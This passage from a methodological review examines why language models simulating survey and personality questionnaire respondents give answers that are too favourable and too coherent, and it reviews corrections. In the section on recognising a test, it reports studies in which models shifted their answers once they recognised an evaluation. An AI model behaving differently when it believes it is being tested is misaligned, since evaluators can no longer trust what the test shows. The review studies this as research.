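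The paper puts the three differences at about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations. These figures look like rounded versions of the coefficients in its logistic regression (1.48, 0.74 and −1.20). Each coefficient is the change in the log odds that a model is post-trained when its score on one trait is a standard deviation higher and its other scores stay the same, which is not the same as the difference in that trait between the two groups of models. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

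Base models are trained to continue text, so they may ignore a questionnaire's answer format. A model that answers at random will average about 3 on a 1 to 5 scale, whatever the trait. Post-training could then appear to lower neuroticism only because the model now responds to the questions. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the base model answers forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. They should also compare the answers of both the base and post-trained models with people's answers.

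Post-training has a similar effect when models judge other people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave 11 base and post-trained models short descriptions that people had rated in four experiments. In one, participants in Germany rated how socially close they could be to the person described. They rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries lower than others, but some models rated people from Syria above people from Poland. Models also rated men up to 0.26 points below women on the seven-point scale, while people showed no significant difference. Such effects were especially strong in post-trained models and on race and gender. Models still showed negative biases against marginalised groups in less explicit tests, so post-training seems to mainly affect how they answer when a question names a sensitive group.

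*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures a broader effect. It compares how much probability models assign, before and after post-training, to the answers people gave in psychology experiments. The post-trained versions assign less. This could be because their answers are more favourable, but it could also be because they are less varied or just different.

Giving a model a persona does not necessarily remove the favourable lean. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models answered as Americans described by their demographics. Averaged over nine questions, all three gave more socially desirable answers than respondents to a large 2020 election survey.

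Post-training has several steps, so comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't isolate the effect of training on people's ratings. Some developers of open models release the versions in between. The ratings are a likely cause if the answers become more favourable only at the step that uses them, but not if the shift is already complete once the model has learned to follow instructions.

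### The assistant's own character

Post-training also gives a model a default character, that of a helpful and even-tempered assistant. A persona may replace this character only partly. In the simplest version of this idea, each simulated score is a weighted average:

simulated score = (1 − *w*) × person's score + *w* × assistant's score

The assistant's score is the same for every persona, so mixing it in both shifts the average and narrows the spread. In the invented example, the standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the weight *w* must be 0.5. For the average to rise from 3.4 to 4.1, the assistant's score must be 4.8, because 0.5 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 4.1. A researcher can check this by giving the model the scale without a persona. A score near 4.8 would support the explanation, and a score of 3.6 would count strongly against it.

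The formula also predicts that scores will rise most for the least motivated personas. A person who scores 2.0 would have a simulated score of 3.4, while a person who scores 4.5 would rise only to 4.65. A general lean towards favourable answers could instead raise all scores by a similar amount, up to the top of the scale.

There appears to be no experiment that isolates the assistant's character, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues' extraversion results fit the formula badly. A mixture should fall between GPT-4o's own score and the real students' average, but the simulated students scored below both and varied more than the real ones. The simulated students' implausibly virtuous answers on the Lie scale fit better, since those answers appeared in every field of study.

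Han, Kocielnik and colleagues also found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion. A persona can therefore override a model's default character in questionnaire answers while barely changing its other behaviour.

### Recognising a test

People often present themselves more favourably when they know someone is assessing them, and models may have learned to do the same. The best-known evidence is that models answered more favourably when Salecha and colleagues showed them more questions at once. A larger batch makes the test easier to recognise, but it also lets the model match its answers to one another. Recognition better explains at least part of the effect, because naming the test made GPT-4's answers more favourable even when it saw only one question at a time.

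More recent evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, including in a different kind of task called Donation Bet. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. Without the note, most models' written reasoning showed little or no sign that they suspected an evaluation, although Kimi's and Qwen's did in a significant share of runs. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, partly because some companies release only summaries of it.

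That experiment shows that the label "evaluation" can change a model's answers. It does not show how often models recognise a personality scale without saying so, or whether a persona weakens the effect.

Recognition may also depend on an item's wording. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four base models with their post-trained versions on a values questionnaire, using both the original items and rewritten ones with fewer cues to what they measure. Post-training raised η², a measure of how sharply answers differ between groups, by an average of 0.196 with the original items but hardly changed it with the rewritten ones (−0.006). The difference went the same way in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few to reach the usual 5% significance level. The result suggests that some effects of post-training depend on recognisable wording, although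 η² does not measure favourability.

A direct test would keep the persona, the items and the number of items per request the same, and change only the stated purpose. One version could describe the questionnaire as a personality assessment, and another as a check on whether the sentences are clear. If recognising a personality test affects the answers, the first version should produce more favourable ones. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might recognise the items whatever the instructions said. The researcher should therefore also ask the model, in a separate session, to identify the source of the items.

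### Answering from the meaning of the items

Simulated answers fit together more closely than favourability alone can explain, possibly because a model works out its answers from what the items mean. Someone who agrees with "I finish what I start" will probably disagree with "I give up easily" because the two statements nearly contradict each other, and a researcher could predict that without asking anyone.

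In 2014 Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues proposed that this holds for human surveys in general. In their semantic theory of survey response, the relations among items depend largely on the items' meanings. To test the theory, researchers convert each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. They then check how well the similarity of two items' embeddings predicts the correlation between people's answers to them.

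The predictions can be good. *semanticfa* (2026) reports that, across three samples, similarity explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between items, and 68% to 87% when the analysis also accounted for which scale each item belonged to. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found that item wording alone recovered the dimensions of a values survey about as well as people's answers did.

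These percentages describe how well wording predicts which items correlate, not which people will score high. The figures in *semanticfa* come from regressions tested on the data used to fit them, so predictions for a new questionnaire would probably be less accurate.

A program can complete a questionnaire using only similarity of meaning. One baseline in *LLMs as survey respondents* starts with some of a person's real answers, written as sentences such as "I agree that …". For each remaining item, it writes out every possible answer in the same form and chooses the one closest in meaning to an answer it already has.

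Three language models received the same real answers. The table shows how well each method reproduced the pattern of relations between items when it started with 20% of the answers. The RV coefficient measures this from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Automated vehicles survey | Light electric vehicles survey |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 0.91–0.94 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Meaning only, Gemini embeddings | 0.74 | 0.95 |
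| Meaning only, SBERT embeddings | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The data from the first survey are public and its topic is widely studied, so the models may have learned about it in training. On the second survey, whose data are not public, the models did no better than matching by meaning. This suggests that models may rely on wording when they know little else about a topic, but two surveys are not enough to show this, because they differ in more than whether their data are public. Matching by meaning also had limits, since the surveys' expected factor models never converged on the answers it produced.

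The theory applies to people as well, so it explains why simulated answers have roughly the right pattern. It explains why the answers fit together too well only if we also assume that slips and personal quirks make people depart from what the wording implies more often than models do. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) adds that similarity scores may reflect shared phrasing as well as shared content, so a model that follows them could link items that people treat as different.

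To test this explanation, a researcher can calculate three numbers for each pair of items: the correlation in the simulated sample, the correlation among people, and the similarity of the wording. The next step is to fit:

simulated correlation = *a* + *b* × human correlation + *c* × similarity

If *c* is clearly positive, the simulated answers follow the wording more closely than people's answers do. A stronger test is to rewrite some items to measure the same trait with less overlap in wording, then give both versions to people and the model. If the model relies more on wording, its correlations should change more than people's.

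### Reading a persona as a single direction

Relations between differently worded items need another explanation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a detailed persona to a single quality, such as "hardworking", and answer every item to match. That would help explain why subscales that are distinct in people's answers often merged in their simulated samples.

The clearest example is the item "I don't like changes", which 31 models answered 20 times for each of 30 personas. A higher answer means a stronger dislike of change. Of the 30 real employees behind the personas, eight had answered 1, thirteen 2, eight 3, and one 4.

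The models' answers correlated strongly with the persona's rating of how relevant recent changes at work were (−0.72 on average, against −0.14 among people) but barely with the real employee's answer (0.05 on average, and 0.26 for the best model).

Three of the employees, all women, illustrate this. A is a 46-year-old manager in services, B is a 48-year-old non-manager in manufacturing, and C is a 29-year-old non-manager in services. The model rows are averages over 20 runs.

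| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of change at work (1–10) | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Personal relevance of the changes (1–10) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Her own answer | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

A and C gave the same two ratings but had very different opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for both of them every time. Gemini 3 Flash used the whole scale and varied more between personas than any other model, but its answers had a correlation of −0.94 with the relevance rating and −0.10 with the employees' own answers. It averaged about 4.6 for B and 2.0 for C, so it reversed their order.

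Averaging explains a small part of the difference between −0.72 and −0.14. The simulated figure uses averages over 20 runs, which contain less random variation than one person's single answer. Repeated answers for one persona varied little, so single simulated answers would still correlate with the rating at about −0.67.

A field that influences many answers can create excess coherence by itself. If two items each correlate at −0.72 with the relevance rating and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.72², or 0.52. At the human value of −0.14, they would correlate at only 0.02. People's answers to the full scale of attitudes to change imply an average correlation of about 0.39 between items, so this one field could raise the simulated correlations above the human level. That assumes other items depend on the rating as much as the item with the −0.72 correlation does,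 which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not test.

The models did not exaggerate the effect of every field. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved scores by 0.49 human SDs on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the education level moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, although only 15 employees had secondary education. Overreading may therefore be limited to fields that seem directly relevant to an item.

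Post-training may encourage models to group favourable traits together. In the base models that Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested, only conscientiousness and agreeableness reliably predicted self-regulation. In the post-trained versions, all five traits did, and extraversion was the strongest predictor, although the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts self-regulation in humans. These relationships were found across models, prompts and repeated runs, so they may not hold across personas.

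The effect of varying only the relevance rating still needs to be tested by rerunning the questionnaire. In the three personas above, relevance and intensity rise and fall together, so a correlation can't separate their effects. If the model reduces the persona to a single direction, varying the relevance rating should also shift answers on scales that have little to do with change. Removing the rating from the persona should then weaken the correlations between those scales.

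### When a model writes the personas

The personas discussed so far describe real people. Many studies instead have a model invent the personas, which can introduce bias before the questionnaire begins.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a yes-or-no personality test and asked for a description of the person behind each set. The test contains no information about race, religion or politics, so the models had to fill these in. Averaged over ten runs, 99% of the people GPT-4o described were white, 85% were agnostic and 0.1% were conservative. From the same answers, GPT-4o described 26% of the people as women, while GPT-3.5 described 91% as women.

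Changing one trait could also change the gender and politics of the person described. When the researchers edited the answers to give the highest possible psychoticism score, the share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 29% to 89%, and the share of progressives rose from 35% to 98%. GPT-3.5 also described more people as progressive after the edit, but almost none as non-binary in either condition. The original answers came from GPT-4o playing students, so the descriptions have no real group whose demographics they should match exactly. Even so, the large differences between models given the same answers must come from the models.

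Invented personas could affect both biases. Too many diligent characters would raise a motivation score, just as too many shy ones could explain the low extraversion of GPT-4o's simulated students. If the model also gives each character details that all fit one theme, the answers may be more coherent than those of real people, whose lives are less consistent.

A researcher can separate the two stages by having one model answer both as personas it invented and as personas built from real records. Suppose that, in the hypothetical example, the average answer is 3.8 for the personas built from records and 4.1 for the invented ones. The choice of personas then accounts for 0.3 points of the 0.7-point gap, and the remaining 0.4 arises when the model answers. The two sets of personas should be similar in length and detail, because the amount of information in a persona can also change the answers.

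### Carry-over from earlier answers

When a model completes a whole questionnaire in one reply, each answer can depend on the ones before it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may settle on an option early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for similarly worded items even when they belong to different subscales. If so, sending the items separately should make the answers less coherent.

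Other studies show that carry-over can increase coherence but is not necessary for it. The models Huang and colleagues tested gave far more closely related answers when their earlier answers were in the context. Song and Hong sent each item separately, yet their simulated answers were still more consistent than human answers with the same average and spread would have been. Something other than carry-over, such as the persona or a lack of random variation, must have produced that consistency.

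Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's split-questionnaire test offers some evidence about why the answers are favourable and tidy, but does not settle the question. Scores changed in all five models when they sent a separate request for each questionnaire or subscale instead of a single request. The largest average effect was 1.26, for Llama 4 Maverick with one request per subscale, and the others were between 0.24 and 0.56. Run-to-run noise alone produces an effect of about 0.09 with 100 personas, which implies roughly 0.16 with the 30 in this test, so splitting the questionnaire probably did change the answers.

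However, the researchers measured coherence only for the single-request answers. The scores could have changed without any change in how closely the answers were related, so carry-over remains a hypothesis. The researchers also describe the split answers as less consistent with the persona, but a difference between the two versions does not show which is more accurate.

Even with the right measures, splitting by subscale would test only part of the idea, because items from the same subscale would still share a request and carry-over could still strengthen the correlations among them. Testing for that effect requires a separate request for each item.

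Repeated runs can also test whether earlier answers influence later ones. Every run of a given persona uses the same description, so the description can't explain differences between runs. If the answers to two items still rise and fall together from run to run, something during the run must link them, and the earlier answers are an obvious candidate. If they are the cause, the link should disappear when each item is sent in a separate request. The audit's 20 runs per persona already provide the data to check whether answers vary together.

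### A preference for typical answers

A model can also lose human variation by choosing the most likely answer too often. Suppose that people who match a persona answer 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If the model's probabilities are proportional to the squares of these, it gives those answers about 11%, 66% and 24% of the time. The average rises only from 4.10 to 4.13, but the standard deviation falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

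Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) report an extreme case in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They ran 14 psychology studies on an early GPT-3.5 model, about 1,000 times each and without personas. In six studies, the model gave the same answer to a key question in almost every run, which made the planned analysis impossible. For example, it chose a kiss from a film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs of one study. In another, it gave the most conservative answer available to a question about its politics in 99.6% of runs. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

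That model is obsolete, but the problem persists. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several recent studies in which post-trained models gave similar outputs whichever identity they were told to adopt. Further training on human answers can widen the spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of answers to 22 questions was 0.06 for an ordinary model, 0.09 after such training, and 0.10 among people. But the trained model's full distributions of answers still differed significantly from the human ones on almost every question.

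The effect on coherence depends on which variation disappears. If the model gives the most typical answer for each persona, the answers become more coherent because slips and quirks vanish while differences between personas remain. If it gives every persona the same answer, as GPT-5.4 mini nearly did on "I don't like changes", there is little variation left to correlate with answers to other items.

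Typical answers can also look like favourable ones, because most people agree with statements such as "I try to be kind". Statements about common failings can help separate the two explanations. Most people would probably agree with "I sometimes put off boring tasks", so a model that favours typical answers should agree, while one that leans towards favourable answers should disagree. A researcher can choose such items by comparing average human answers with separate ratings of how desirable each answer is.

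### Whether the model has memorised the questionnaire

A model that saw a questionnaire and its published results in training could reproduce the expected answers without simulating anyone. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether their 37 models could recite the Lithuanian items. They asked for an item by its number, or showed the previous item and asked for the next, and counted a reply as substantially verbatim if it differed from the published text by no more than about 30%.

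The most successful model, Qwen 3.5 397B, recited items correctly 4.7% of the time, and 22 models never did. When models failed, they often said they did not know or made up a plausible item. A model's ability to recite items was unrelated to its similarity to the human data (a rank correlation of −0.04).

This is good evidence that verbatim memory of the Lithuanian text does not explain the similarity scores, but the models may still know the questionnaires in other forms. GLM 5.1, for example, could not produce the Lithuanian wording of the work performance questionnaire, but it wrote English notes that matched the original English version. The analysis also compared recall only with overall similarity, not with favourability or excess coherence.

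Models can know a lot about a test without being able to recite it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known English questionnaires. The models' attempts to reproduce the items were on average no closer in meaning to the real text than a short definition of the trait was (similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.32). Yet they matched items to traits almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on average. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by only 0.10 points on average.

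The researchers treat all these abilities as signs that the questionnaires were in the training data, but matching items to traits is weak evidence of that, because anyone who understands the word "extraversion" can see that "I am talkative" belongs to it. The paper compares the models with random guessing, but a fairer comparison would be with a careful reader who had never seen the test. GPT-5 filled in a missing keyword in 79% of items, which suggests memory more strongly, although it could have guessed some of those words from context.

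The favourable shift that Salecha and colleagues found also persisted when the questions were paraphrased, but a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a model could still apply what it had learned about the original. A stronger test would use a questionnaire written after the model's training ended and compare the model's answers with new ones collected from people at the same time. If the simulated answers were still too favourable and too coherent, memory of that questionnaire could not be the reason, though the model could still draw on general knowledge of similar tests.

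## Reducing the bias and checking that the correction worked

Matching the human average and spread takes only arithmetic. In the running example, subtracting 0.7 from every simulated score lowers the average from 4.1 to the human 3.4. Doubling each score's distance from the average then raises the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.8. Both figures now match the human ones, but the simulated respondents are still ranked in the same order, so any persona the model wrongly scored above another is still above it.

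A correction can also erase real differences. An instruction that made every simulated respondent answer 3 would remove most of the positivity bias, but also every difference between personas. A good correction brings the average, the spread and the correlations between items closer to human data. It should also preserve or improve the correlation between people's answers and their simulated counterparts' answers.

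Researchers have to test the correction on people whose answers they did not use to choose it. With 100 people, they could tune on 50 and test on the other 50. If the human SD is 0.8, the difference between the two halves' averages has a standard error of 0.16 points. If a corrected sample matches the first half's average, missing the second half's by 0.16 does not mean the correction failed, but missing it by 0.4 probably does.

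### Asking for realistic answers

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. In one experiment, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the whole scale, to vary their answers as a real person naturally would, and not to be too agreeable or consistent. In another, they gave the models the standard prompt plus the complete answers of three real employees who were not among the 100 people the models were imitating.

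| | Standard prompt | Extra instruction | Three human examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD of a respondent's answers across items | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Answers at the ends of the scale | 4% | 10% | 4% | 27% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 37% | 32% | 38% | 21% |
| Acquiescence relative to people, in human SDs | +0.21 | +0.33 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Match to human item correlations (0 to 1) | 0.682 | 0.663 | 0.664 | |

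The instruction closed almost half of the gap in spread, but the correlations matched the human ones slightly less well. Acquiescence rose, even though the instruction included a warning against it. Some of the added spread may be random scatter, which repeated runs would reveal.

The three examples changed almost nothing. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the problem is structural and not a matter of prompting. One instruction and one set of examples are weak evidence for that, especially since the standard prompt already asked for the full range of the scale. Three people's answers also contain very little information about how 68 items correlate.

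### Rewording the questions

Survey researchers have long used indirect questions and promises of confidentiality to get more honest answers from people. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tests whether similar techniques work on language models answering the 2020 election survey.

One change was to use more neutral wording and ask what "this respondent" would think instead of addressing the model as the respondent. Another reversed the question. The other two added text before the question, either an instruction to value logic and objectivity or a request for sincerity with a promise not to judge.

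The table shows how each change affected the desirability gap, which is the distance between simulated and human answers along the line from undesirable to desirable. The gap runs from 0 to 1 and ignores direction, so a negative change means the simulated answers moved closer to the human ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the original questions | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
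| Neutral third-person wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Call for logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Call for sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Only three of these changes had effects consistent enough across questions to rule out chance. The neutral third-person wording helped Llama 3.1 8B, while the calls for logic and for sincerity made GPT-4.1-mini worse. In a separate test, third-person framing without the other edits reliably reduced the gap for both models. Third-person framing is therefore the most promising change to try on a personality scale, and it leaves the items intact.

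Reversing a question can change its meaning. The original gender-role question was about a man working while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed one was about a couple sharing both. All three models matched people's answers much less closely on the reversed version, but those people had answered the original question.

A correction can make answers less desirable without making them more accurate. Llama 3.1 70B already supported gay marriage less often than the American respondents did, and the neutral wording moved its answers further towards opposition. The paper therefore counts a change as reducing bias only if the model's answers were too favourable to begin with and the change shrinks both the desirability gap and the overall distance from the human distribution. Researchers can apply the same rule to personality items, but the study examines questions one at a time, so it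 offers no evidence about excess coherence.

### Adding interviews

Fuller profiles sometimes help, and an interview provides one of the fullest. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues used interviews of about 15 to 25 minutes with 19 staff members of after-school programmes in the south-eastern United States. The staff had also completed a 15-item questionnaire on why they exercise, answering on a scale from 1 to 6. The items covered motives ranging from outside pressure to enjoyment.

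GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then filled in the questionnaire as each person. The prompts contained the interview, the person's demographics, both, or neither. Correlations between simulated and real answers ranged from about 0.50 to 0.73. They were higher when the prompt included the interview, and adding demographics made little difference.

The correlations were at least 0.50 even when the prompt contained no personal information. They pool all 15 items, so a model can raise its correlation just by predicting which items most people agree with. The improvement over that prompt is therefore a better guide to what the interviews contributed than the correlation itself.

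The interviews made Claude's and GPT's answers more varied, but the answers in every condition still varied much less than the staff's. The models' average answers were also too extreme, showing stronger disagreement with items the staff tended to reject and stronger agreement with items the staff tended to accept. Some of the largest errors were on "I feel ashamed when I miss an exercise session" and "I feel like a failure when I haven't exercised in a while". The staff's average answers to these were moderate, while the models' averages showed stronger disagreement.

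Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with negative emotional wording. A bias towards favourable answers would produce the same pattern on these two items, as would interviews in which shame never came up.

They also report that the models did not recover the questionnaire's structure. Their evidence is the error in an index that combines the four subscales into one score. Adding personal information reduced this error only for Claude. But the index does not test whether the right items group together, and 19 people are too few to test that.

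The interviews covered motivation for physical activity, so the models were partly translating what people had said into ratings. This approach could be useful for old interviews whose participants never filled in a questionnaire. For a new study, it would usually be easier to give people the 15 items.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Forced choice changes the questionnaire instead of the prompt. The respondent compares two equally desirable statements, so neither answer looks better. One of Okada and colleagues' pairs is "Get chores done right away", which measures conscientiousness, and "Make friends easily", which measures extraversion. Both have a desirability rating of 8.07 out of 9. The respondent answers on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate).

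Counting choices is a poor way to score such a questionnaire. Suppose it has 30 pairs of statements covering five traits, every statement is forward-keyed, and each choice gives one point to the trait behind the chosen statement. Everyone gets 30 points in total, so someone high on all five traits and someone low on all five could both score 6 on each.

The fixed total also forces the traits to correlate negatively. If the five scores have equal variances, their average correlation is −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25. Simple scoring would therefore appear to remove excess coherence, whatever the respondents were like.

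Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has an appeal to the respondent, equal to the trait level multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects the trait. The multiplier is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

difference = (appeal of right statement − appeal of left statement) / √2

The model estimates how strongly each statement reflects its trait and where the boundaries between the seven options lie. With these estimates, it can place respondents on a common scale for each trait instead of dividing a fixed number of points among the traits.

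An optimisation program chose 30 pairs from 98 statements, balancing the traits and keeping the desirability ratings within each pair as close as possible. The paired ratings differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

Instructing the models to make a good impression produced a significant favourable shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only 4 with forced choice. The other 41 forced-choice shifts may not have been zero, because with 50 personas a moderate shift could miss the strict significance threshold.

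The paired-comparison format also made it harder to recover the personalities assigned to the personas. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated traits stayed above 0.50, but it was often higher with ratings. Having less data may explain some of the loss, since the same 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

The pairs have a more basic limitation. In all 30, either both statements point to the favourable end of their traits or both point to the unfavourable end. If a respondent becomes equally more favourable on all five traits, the appeal of both statements in a pair changes by about the same amount, so the answer stays the same.

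The shifts are therefore smaller partly because the format can barely detect a general improvement, whether faked or real. A persona who really is better than average on every trait may look average. To measure how much of this difference the estimates retain, a researcher could average each persona's five assigned traits, with neuroticism reversed, and correlate that average with the same average of the estimated traits.

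The study has no human answers to the 30 pairs, so it cannot show whether forced choice makes simulated respondents more like people. A researcher who wants to measure motivation with forced choice would need new pairs, new desirability ratings and human answers to the same pairs. Unflattering statements, such as those about amotivation, would need to be paired with equally unflattering ones.

### Asking for a whole distribution

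One remedy for the models' preference for typical answers is to ask for a distribution instead of a single rating, for example 10% for option 2, 30% for option 3, 45% for option 4 and 15% for option 5.

Researchers can obtain a distribution of answers from a model in several ways. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes asking for percentages three times and averaging them, asking for a single answer five times, and asking for single answers to paraphrased prompts. Five single answers give only a rough distribution, because each share has to be a multiple of 20%. Researchers can also read the probabilities the model assigns to each option, if the developer makes them available.

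Stated percentages seem to match people's answers best. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them because earlier work found that they outperformed both internal probabilities and a list of answers generated in one go. Internal probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options.

However, a good match can be accidental. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the open model OLMo 3.1 stated percentages without being told whom to represent. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest match to these percentages, because Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly across the options. Researchers should therefore also compare the human answers with an even split, which requires no model. According to the paper, stated percentages reproduce the shape of human opinion, while internal probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer.

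Another approach is to let the model answer in words, then convert the text into ratings based on how close its meaning is to each option. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) uses this approach because models that give numbers directly tend to produce distributions that are too narrow. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the match between simulated answers and those of individual people also depended strongly on the method used to obtain the simulated answers.

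For a scale with several items, getting each item's distribution right does not guarantee the right spread of scale scores. Suppose four items each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.40 among people. Their average, the scale score, has a standard deviation of 0.74. If a researcher draws each answer separately from the correct overall distribution, the items do not correlate, and the standard deviation of the scale score falls to 0.50, so the spread is again compressed even though each item's distribution is correct. Differences between personas would restore some of the correlation, but only to the extent that the model's percentages vary between personas.

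### Training the model on human answers

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to give the answers in a set of human data. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on a survey of 1,466 South Koreans from May 2020. The respondents rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The researchers used the answers of 74 respondents for tuning and tested every method on the other 1,392.

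Each person's discernment score is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The table compares simulated and human scores in three ways. "Relations" is how closely the correlations between discernment and 12 personal characteristics in the simulated data match those in the human data, where 1 is perfect. "Distance" is how far apart the two distributions of scores are, where 0 is perfect. "Individuals" is the correlation between people's scores and those of their simulated counterparts.

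| Method | Relations | Distance | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, all items together | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Profile only, one item at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five human examples, all items together | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five human examples, one item at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

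Fine-tuning needs testing like any other correction, even when the training data are good. Two methods fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-8B, on data from the same 74 people and differed only in how they produced the answer. The best method tested passed the model's internal state to a small classifier that chose among the options. The other had the model write its answer as text and was one of the weakest, doing worse on all three measures than asking about one item at a time with no human data.

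Human examples had a larger effect here than in the Lithuanian audit. When the model answered all items together, the examples brought the distribution of answers much closer to people's but made the relations between answers and personal characteristics slightly less accurate. When it answered one item at a time, these relations became clearly less accurate. Checking only the distribution would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

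Even the best method left most of the differences between individuals unexplained, and its correlations with personal characteristics were on average 28% too large. Choi and colleagues also found that accuracy varied between demographic groups. They drew the 74 people only once, so a different draw might change the ranking. A comparison with an ordinary regression fitted to the same 74 people would show how much the language model adds.

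Other projects have trained on far more data. Choi and colleagues describe one by Kolluri and colleagues that used about 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants. The two resulting models predicted new experiments with 30% and 26% less error than GPT-4o.

The data a researcher should hold out for testing depends on how they will use the model. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates two tasks. In the first, the model trains on some people's answers to a question and predicts other people's answers to the same question. In the second, it predicts answers to new questions or from new populations. Success at the first does not guarantee success at the second, so a researcher who plans to simulate a new motivation scale should hold out some whole scales as well as some people.

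Matching distributions after training does not ensure realistic coherence either, as Huang and colleagues' trained models showed when they answered each question separately.

### Correcting an average with a human subsample

The final method leaves the simulated answers alone and corrects the estimate calculated from them. It requires human answers from a random subsample of the population, plus a simulated counterpart for each of those people:

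corrected average = average of all simulated answers + (average of the people − average of their counterparts)

Suppose 1,000 simulated respondents average 4.1. A separate group of 100 people average 3.4, and their simulated counterparts average 4.0. The model is 0.6 points too favourable for these people, so the corrected average is 4.1 + (3.4 − 4.0) = 3.5.

The result is higher than the people's own average because their counterparts scored 0.1 points below the larger simulated group. The method therefore treats the 100 people as slightly less motivated than the population, which is reasonable only if both groups represent the same population. With a simulated standard deviation of 0.4, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.4 standard errors, large enough to justify checking how the researcher chose the two groups.

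The correction removes the model's average error, but it does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. Let *h* and *s* be the human and simulated standard deviations, *r* the correlation between people and their counterparts, *n* the number of people, and *N* the number of other simulated respondents. The variance of the corrected average is:

*s*² / *N* + (*h*² + *s*² − 2*rhs*) / *n*

With the running example's standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4, this gives:

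| Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 people alone | 0.080 | 100 |
| Corrected, *r* = 0.05 | 0.089 | 82 |
| Corrected, *r* = 0.6 | 0.066 | 148 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a correlation of 0.05 between real and simulated answers to "I don't like changes". At that level, the correction loses as much precision as discarding 18 human respondents. Generating more simulated respondents hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 0.088. In this example, the correlation has to exceed 0.275 before the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human answers alone.

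A weight *w* can prevent most of the damage:

corrected average = average of the people + *w* × (average of all simulated answers − average of the counterparts)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulated answers. The estimate is most precise when *w* = *rh* / (*s*(1 + *n*/*N*)). If the correlation is 0.05, the weight is 0.09 and the estimate is 3.41, almost the same as the human average. If the correlation is 0.6, the weight is 1.09 and the estimate is 3.51. Researchers have to estimate the weight from the human subsample, which adds some error when the subsample is small.

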